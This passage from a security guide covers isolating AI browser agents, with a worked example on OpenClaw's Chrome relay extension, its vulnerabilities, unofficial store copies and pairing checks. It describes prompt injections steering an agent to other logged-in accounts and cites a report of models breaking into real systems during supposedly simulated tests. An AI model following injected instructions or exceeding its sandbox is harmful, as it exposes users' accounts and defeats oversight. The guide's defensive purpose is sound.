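The second profile provides nearly all the benefit of separation when the agent only uses a browser, but little when the agent can run commands, because those commands can reach the daily profile's files. The virtual machine keeps those files out of reach, provided that the agent's commands run inside it and don't escape.

In the separated setups, malware on the main computer can reach 41 logins instead of 40, because the user has created another account for the agent. Moving the agent's browser to a separate computer would reduce that to 40, as long as the user doesn't also sign in to the agent's account on the main one. A malicious extension in the daily profile can still reach the 40 logins there, wherever the agent runs.

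The number of logins doesn't show how much access each one gives an attacker. If the agent's only login is the user's main email account, an attacker may be able to use it to reset the passwords of many other services. Dedicated accounts should therefore use a separate recovery address.

### What separation costs

The most common drawback of separation is having to sign in again. If the user deletes the profile after every task, somebody has to sign in before the next one, which makes unattended work difficult. A snapshot taken after signing in avoids this, but it contains working cookies and needs the same protection as a password. For a single low-risk account, keeping the profile may be a reasonable compromise.

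Websites may also require an extra code when they don't recognise a browser, and they won't recognise a new profile. Some sites block automated browsers altogether, and a hosted browser is more likely to be blocked because it connects from a data centre. If a site offers an official interface for programs, using it is usually more dependable than trying to make the agent's browser look like a person's.

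Every extra browser and operating system also needs updates. The Chromium project warns that Chrome for Testing doesn't update itself and is unsafe for untrusted websites. It is suitable for testing an extension on known pages, but an agent that reads the open web is safer in ordinary Chrome with a separate directory and an extension from the store. If the agent has to use Chrome for Testing, the user should install the current version before each job and limit the agent to trusted sites.

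Users of a built-in browser depend on the app's maker for security patches. In October 2025, OX Security reported 94 known vulnerabilities in the outdated browser software inside the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf, and users couldn't patch them themselves.

### Testing the separation

A setup that looks isolated can still have a gap. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes models that broke into real systems during supposedly simulated tests because a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. A few harmless checks can catch such mistakes before the agent receives a real login.

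To test whether the agent can reach their files, the user can put a text file containing a random phrase in their own documents folder. They then try to open it from the agent's browser and, if the agent can run commands, ask it to find the phrase. Both attempts should fail. The same test should succeed with a file inside the agent's environment, which shows that the search works.

To test whether the two browsers share sessions, the user can set a cookie with a recognisable value on a test site in the everyday browser, then visit the site in the agent's browser. The site should not receive the cookie. This doesn't show whether a program can read the everyday browser's files, so an agent with a terminal should also try to list the everyday profile's folder. With a separate operating-system account or stronger separation, it should get an error or find no such folder.

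To test the network restrictions, the user can try to reach a harmless address that isn't on the allowlist, preferably on a server whose logs they can read. The agent's browser should fail to reach it, and so should a command-line program on the same machine, because some blocks apply only to the browser. The router's address should also be unreachable, and an allowed site should still load. The server's log is better evidence than an error in the browser, which can appear even after the request has reached the server.

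These tests are worth repeating after updates to the browser, the virtual machine software or the firewall rules. If the user deletes the profile after each task, they can leave a marked cookie and a bookmark in it, then check that both are gone when the next task starts.

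## Worked example: OpenClaw's Chrome extension

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. In 2026, people installed an extension for it first from a folder, then from unofficial Chrome Web Store listings, and finally from an official listing. The makers also document its permissions and security checks in detail, so it is a good product for trying out the whole procedure.

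### How a command reaches the page

The design has three parts: a control service, a relay and the extension. The control service receives the agent's browser commands. According to the third-party guide *explain openclaw*, it normally runs inside the Gateway, a long-running process that also handles messages, sessions and tools. The relay is a small server that accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. It offers the control service a DevTools Protocol connection, as if it were a browser, and passes the commands to the extension. The extension uses the debugger permission to carry them out in a tab.

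Suppose someone on a train texts OpenClaw, asking it to check a delivery date on a supplier's portal. The model chooses a link to click, and the command travels through the relay and the extension to Chrome on the person's home computer.

The Gateway can also run on a rented server while Chrome runs on a laptop. The extension can connect directly to that server, in which case the laptop needs no other OpenClaw software. But anyone who takes over the server can then act in the laptop's browser. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* treats browser control through a remote Gateway as equivalent to operator access to everything the Chrome profile can reach.

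### Why there is an extension at all

OpenClaw has three built-in browser options. The default, `openclaw`, is a separate browser with its own user data directory. The `user` option attaches to the user's everyday Chrome through Google's Chrome DevTools MCP server, and `chrome` uses the extension.

The extension is for users who are away from the computer and can't click the consent dialog that opens on attachment. Chrome's debugging banner is then the only sign on the page that a debugger is attached, and anyone at the computer can dismiss it.

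OpenClaw's *Multi-profile and existing-session attach* describes attaching to an existing session as riskier than using the isolated browser because the agent can act in the user's signed-in session. The same reasoning applies to the extension.

Since August 2026, some Mac users have had another way to give the agent an existing login. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* describes copying cookies from the everyday browser into the isolated one after the user approves access with Touch ID or the Mac's password store. The person on the train could copy only the portal's cookies before leaving home. This can fail because some sites keep login data outside cookies, and a session bound to a device may require a new sign-in. Copying cookies is still worth trying before the extension because it gives the agent one login instead of a whole profile.

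### January to March: the first unpacked version

The installation instructions from OpenClaw (2026) date from January 15. Users ran a command that copied the extension to a fixed folder, then turned on developer mode and loaded the folder. This gave them the makers' own code with no other publisher involved, but they had to keep developer mode on and reload the extension after each update.

The most serious known flaw of this period was in the relay. One of its connections required no password, apparently on the assumption that any connection from the same computer was safe. But scripts on web pages also run on the user's computer. According to GitHub's *GHSA-MR32-VWC2-5J6H* (2026), a website open in the browser could potentially connect to the relay, read cookies from other tabs and run code in them.

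NIST's *CVE-2026-28458* (2026) records that the flaw affected OpenClaw versions from 2026.1.20 until the fix in 2026.2.1, and only people who had installed and enabled the extension. The relay was part of the OpenClaw program, so store review of the extension would probably not have caught the flaw, and updating the extension couldn't fix it. Anyone who checks a relay extension also has to check the program it connects to.

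### The unofficial store copies

Many users found the manual installation difficult, and the makers hadn't published the extension in any store. An independent developer trading as FUNc Lab therefore took the extension out of the official package and put it in the Chrome Web Store. The listing, Chrome Web Store's *OpenClaw Browser Relay* (2026), showed 20,000 users in February and described the code as unmodified.

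Other publishers also put copies on the Chrome Web Store. *OpenClaw Browser Relay for Chrome*, from a publisher called The Cyber Jury, showed 30,000 users. It had a changed interface but, according to its listing, the same core code. A third copy, *OpenClaw Browser Relay*, had 7,000 users and was clearly labeled unofficial.

These copies had passed store review, and users could leave developer mode off.

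But the copies also updated automatically, and The Cyber Jury's copy shows why that is dangerous. According to its listing on February 21, the extension communicated only with a relay on the user's computer and sent no data elsewhere. By April 29, the Chrome Web Store listed the extension with the same ID as *OpenClaw Browser Relay - Powered by PaioClaw*, which routed browser commands through a remote server and required a PaioClaw account.

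The new listing disclosed the change, and users apparently had to sign up before the remote connection worked. But the change reversed a promise that people had relied on when they installed the extension less than ten weeks earlier. A dishonest publisher could have made a similar change without disclosing it, and Chrome would have asked users for approval only if the update requested new permissions.

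An unofficial copy can also fall behind the program it works with. From February 19, OpenClaw's instructions listed a Gateway token as a required setting. FUNc Lab didn't update its copy between February 10 and February 27, so its users may have gone more than a week without the new setting.

Then, in March, OpenClaw's makers removed the extension. Their *!refactor(browser)* deleted the relay and the extension's files, and included instructions for users to move to attachment. OpenClaw's April documentation offered only the isolated browser and attachment.

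The unofficial copies stayed in the Chrome Web Store. In May, FUNc Lab's *OpenClaw Browser Relay* was listed with 100,000 users, although it had not been updated since before the removal. In the listing, FUNc Lab blamed most failures on weak models and recommended a prompt that told OpenClaw to use its isolated browser, which doesn't need the extension. People who followed this advice or updated OpenClaw still had a powerful extension installed that did nothing for them. With that many users and the debugger permission, the extension would also be an attractive purchase for an attacker like the one who took over QuickLens.

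### Was an unofficial store copy safer than the official unpacked one?

For most people, the official unpacked copy was safer than an unofficial one. Someone who runs OpenClaw already trusts its makers with a program on the computer, and the unpacked copy came in the same package, so installing it didn't mean trusting another publisher. An unofficial copy gave a second, often unknown publisher the power to change code in the user's browser at any time.

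Store review only partly makes up for this, because reviewers don't certify that a copy matches the original. A careful user could have compared the small FUNc Lab extension with the official folder, but the result would have been valid only until the next update.

The unofficial copy makes the most sense for someone who would leave developer mode on, load other folders from the internet and never update OpenClaw's extension. Even that person would have been better off using the isolated browser, which required no extension.

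### July to October: the official extension returns

By July 2026, OpenClaw's makers had brought back an extension. Users loaded it unpacked and connected it to the relay by copying a secret pairing string into its popup. The August release, v2026.8.1, made the Chrome Web Store the main way to install it and let the official store version pair automatically.

By late October, OpenClaw recommended the store version for normal use and kept the unpacked copy for development. On a Mac, one command registers the local pairing program and sends Chrome a request to install the extension. The user still has to approve the installation in Chrome. Windows and Linux users add the extension from the store themselves.

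An earlier October version of OpenClaw's documentation describes a Mac app that prepared all this automatically after launch. In the later version, the app waits until the user chooses "Set up Chrome on this device". This is better because someone who only wants the isolated browser shouldn't find a request for a debugger extension in Chrome.

The official store version is overall the best of the three ways to install the extension. It requires neither developer mode nor an unofficial publisher, though a stolen publisher account becomes a risk again. It may also lag behind the version in OpenClaw's package, and some protections work only when both the extension and the program are up to date. Users should reach the store page through OpenClaw's own setup or documentation, since a store search may turn up a copy with almost the same name.

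### What the permission list leaves out

The extension requests six permissions:

| Permission | What OpenClaw uses it for |
|---|---|
| `debugger` | Sends DevTools Protocol commands to tabs |
| `tabs` and `tabGroups` | Find tabs and enforce the user's choice of which ones to share |
| `storage` | Saves the pairing and settings |
| `alarms` | Wakes the extension so that it can reconnect |
| `nativeMessaging` | Contacts the local program for pairing or to start the relay |

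The extension doesn't request `scripting`, `activeTab`, `contextMenus` or `sidePanel`. The August release had a chat assistant for individual tabs and a way to send pages to the main conversation, but the makers had removed both by October. The popup now shows the connection and lets the user pause a tab. Having fewer features leaves less code to check and fewer places where a page or another extension could interfere.

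However, the short list is a poor guide to how much harm the extension could do. Without `scripting`, the extension can still run code in a page through the debugger. The list also omits `cookies`, but according to the February advisory, DevTools Protocol commands sent through the relay could read cookies.

OpenClaw's relay also accepts many more commands than clicks and typing. Other programs with the relay's key can connect to it, run code in pages and intercept network requests. A request filter such as CELLMATE assumes that the agent has no developer tools, so it would be unreliable in the same browser.

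### Shared tabs and the default of all tabs

In July, the agent could see and control only tabs in a tab group named OpenClaw. Users dragged a tab into the group to share it and dragged it out to withdraw access. Tabs the agent opened joined the group automatically.

The extension now has two modes. "Selected tabs" works like the July version. "All tabs" gives the agent every ordinary tab in the profile except those the user has paused, and a pause lasts only for the current browser session. New automatic pairings use "All tabs", while older pairings keep the mode they had. Two people with the same version can be in different modes, so each should check the extension's Settings page.

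The older boundary restricted which open tabs the agent could use, but the agent could still open a new tab or navigate a shared one to another site, and the browser would send that site's cookies. If the user shared only the supplier's portal, a prompt injection there could still direct the agent to the user's webmail.

"Selected tabs" protects content that exists only in an open tab, such as a half-written letter or a password vault unlocked on a web page. It also keeps the agent from reading an unrelated page that contains a prompt injection. These are good reasons to choose it in a daily profile, even though it doesn't limit the agent to a few accounts.

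Both modes exclude private windows, Chrome's internal pages and other extensions' pages. Chrome also blocks the extension from debugging the Chrome Web Store, so the agent can't use the extension to install anything there. The agent can open local files only if the extension has access to file URLs, which is off by default in the store version.

The user has to restrict sites through OpenClaw's own settings. By default, OpenClaw blocks addresses on private networks, such as a router's settings page. The user can block other sites by adding them to `blockedHostnames`, but `*.example.com` doesn't cover `example.com` itself, so blocking a bank usually takes two entries. The makers warn that some traffic can get past these checks, including redirects and the first request from a pop-up window. They recommend a proxy or network isolation when a block has to be complete.

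### How the extension and the local program identify each other

Automatic pairing has to verify that the official extension is requesting access and that the program listening on the relay's port is OpenClaw's relay.

1. During setup, OpenClaw registers a small pairing program with Chrome. On a Mac or Linux, the registration lists the official store ID and the IDs that Chrome derives from the folders of OpenClaw's own unpacked copies. Chrome refuses to connect any other extension.
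2. The extension opens a connection and sends one short request containing a fresh random number. The pairing program checks which extension Chrome reports as the sender, and rejects the request if it is too long or contains unexpected fields.
3. The pairing program returns the pairing details for that computer and exits. A request can't make it start a program of the sender's choosing.
4. When the extension connects to the relay, the relay first has to answer with a signature that only a holder of the shared key could make.
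5. The extension checks the signature and sends its own proof, an HMAC, which is a short code computed from the key and the details of the connection. The proof expires quickly and works once, on that connection only.

The order of the last two steps matters. In the older scheme, a client sent a secret token when it connected, so a malicious program occupying the relay's port could have collected it. The new scheme never sends the long-term key over the connection. The Gateway's relay still accepts the old scheme by default during a transition period. Once all the user's programs support the new scheme, the user should set `browser.extensionRelay.allowLegacyAuth` to `false`.

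Step 1 relies on the extension's ID, which a modified unpacked copy can share with the store version. OpenClaw's makers warn that Chrome can give such a copy the same access to the pairing program as the store version, so they advise users to load only development copies they trust.

Users of the store version can close most of this gap by keeping developer mode off, because Chrome then disables unpacked extensions. Developers who need the mode should use a separate profile for it. None of these checks stops malware that runs as the user, because it can read the relay's key from disk.

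The checks also don't verify who wrote the agent's instructions, which OpenClaw may receive through WhatsApp or Telegram. If the user is signed in to the web version of that app, a malicious extension in the same browser could presumably message the agent as the user, much as Weizman's extension sent tasks through Dispatch. Strong authentication between the relay and the extension wouldn't prevent this, because the command would arrive through the normal chat.

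### The checklist for two users

Suppose Ruth and Omar both use OpenClaw on Macs. Ruth sends it tasks from her phone. She needs her employer's internal tools, which work only in her daily Chrome profile, and that profile is signed in to 40 services. Omar wants OpenClaw to file his expense claims, so he makes a second Chrome profile for it, signed in only to an expenses account created for the agent.

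| Check | Ruth, daily profile | Omar, dedicated profile |
|---|---|---|
| Need for the extension | Yes, because nobody is at her desk to approve an attachment | Not strictly; the isolated browser would probably do the job, but he wants to step in from his usual Chrome |
| Installation | Official store version, through OpenClaw's setup | The same; Chrome may offer the extension in all his profiles, so he approves it only in the new one |
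| Leftovers | Removes any unofficial copy and turns developer mode off | Nothing to remove in a new profile |
| Tab access | Changes "All tabs" to "Selected tabs" | Leaves "All tabs", since every tab belongs to the agent |
| Local files | Keeps access to file addresses off | The same |
| Sites | Blocks her bank, personal email and password manager in OpenClaw | Has no other accounts in the profile, and keeps it signed out of Google |
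| Other extensions | Removes those she can spare and restricts the rest to the sites they need | Installs none |
| Chat app | Stays signed out of its web version in this browser | Stays signed out of it in every browser that has other extensions |
| Relay | Turns the old authentication off after updating | The same |
| Commands outside the browser | Turns off tools that can run programs or read her files | The same, or moves OpenClaw and the browser to a virtual machine |
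| When the agent isn't needed | Uses "Disconnect and disable automatic setup" | The same |

Stopping the Gateway may not stop the relay, so the last row is worth following exactly. On macOS or Linux, the extension can have the pairing program start a separate relay, which stays open as long as a client is connected to it. Disconnecting in the extension's settings ends its debugging sessions, revokes the pairing and prevents the extension from reconnecting by itself.

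Ruth's setup leaves most of her accounts exposed. A prompt injection in one internal page can send the agent to any of the 40 services that she hasn't blocked, and the blocks can fail. The other extensions can alter what the agent reads. She is also away while the agent works, so she won't see the debugging banner or a strange tab opening. If her employer manages her browser, its administrator could add the sensitive sites to `runtime_blocked_hosts`, which Chrome enforces without relying on OpenClaw. Otherwise, she should connect the extension only for the trips when she needs it, and keep tasks that involve strangers' emails or public pages in the isolated browser.

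Omar's agent can still submit a false claim if a receipt misleads it, so he should limit its account to creating drafts. A malicious update to the extension could also misuse that account, but not the logins in his daily profile. Those logins remain exposed to malware on the Mac, and to the agent if he later gives OpenClaw a tool that runs commands under his own macOS account.
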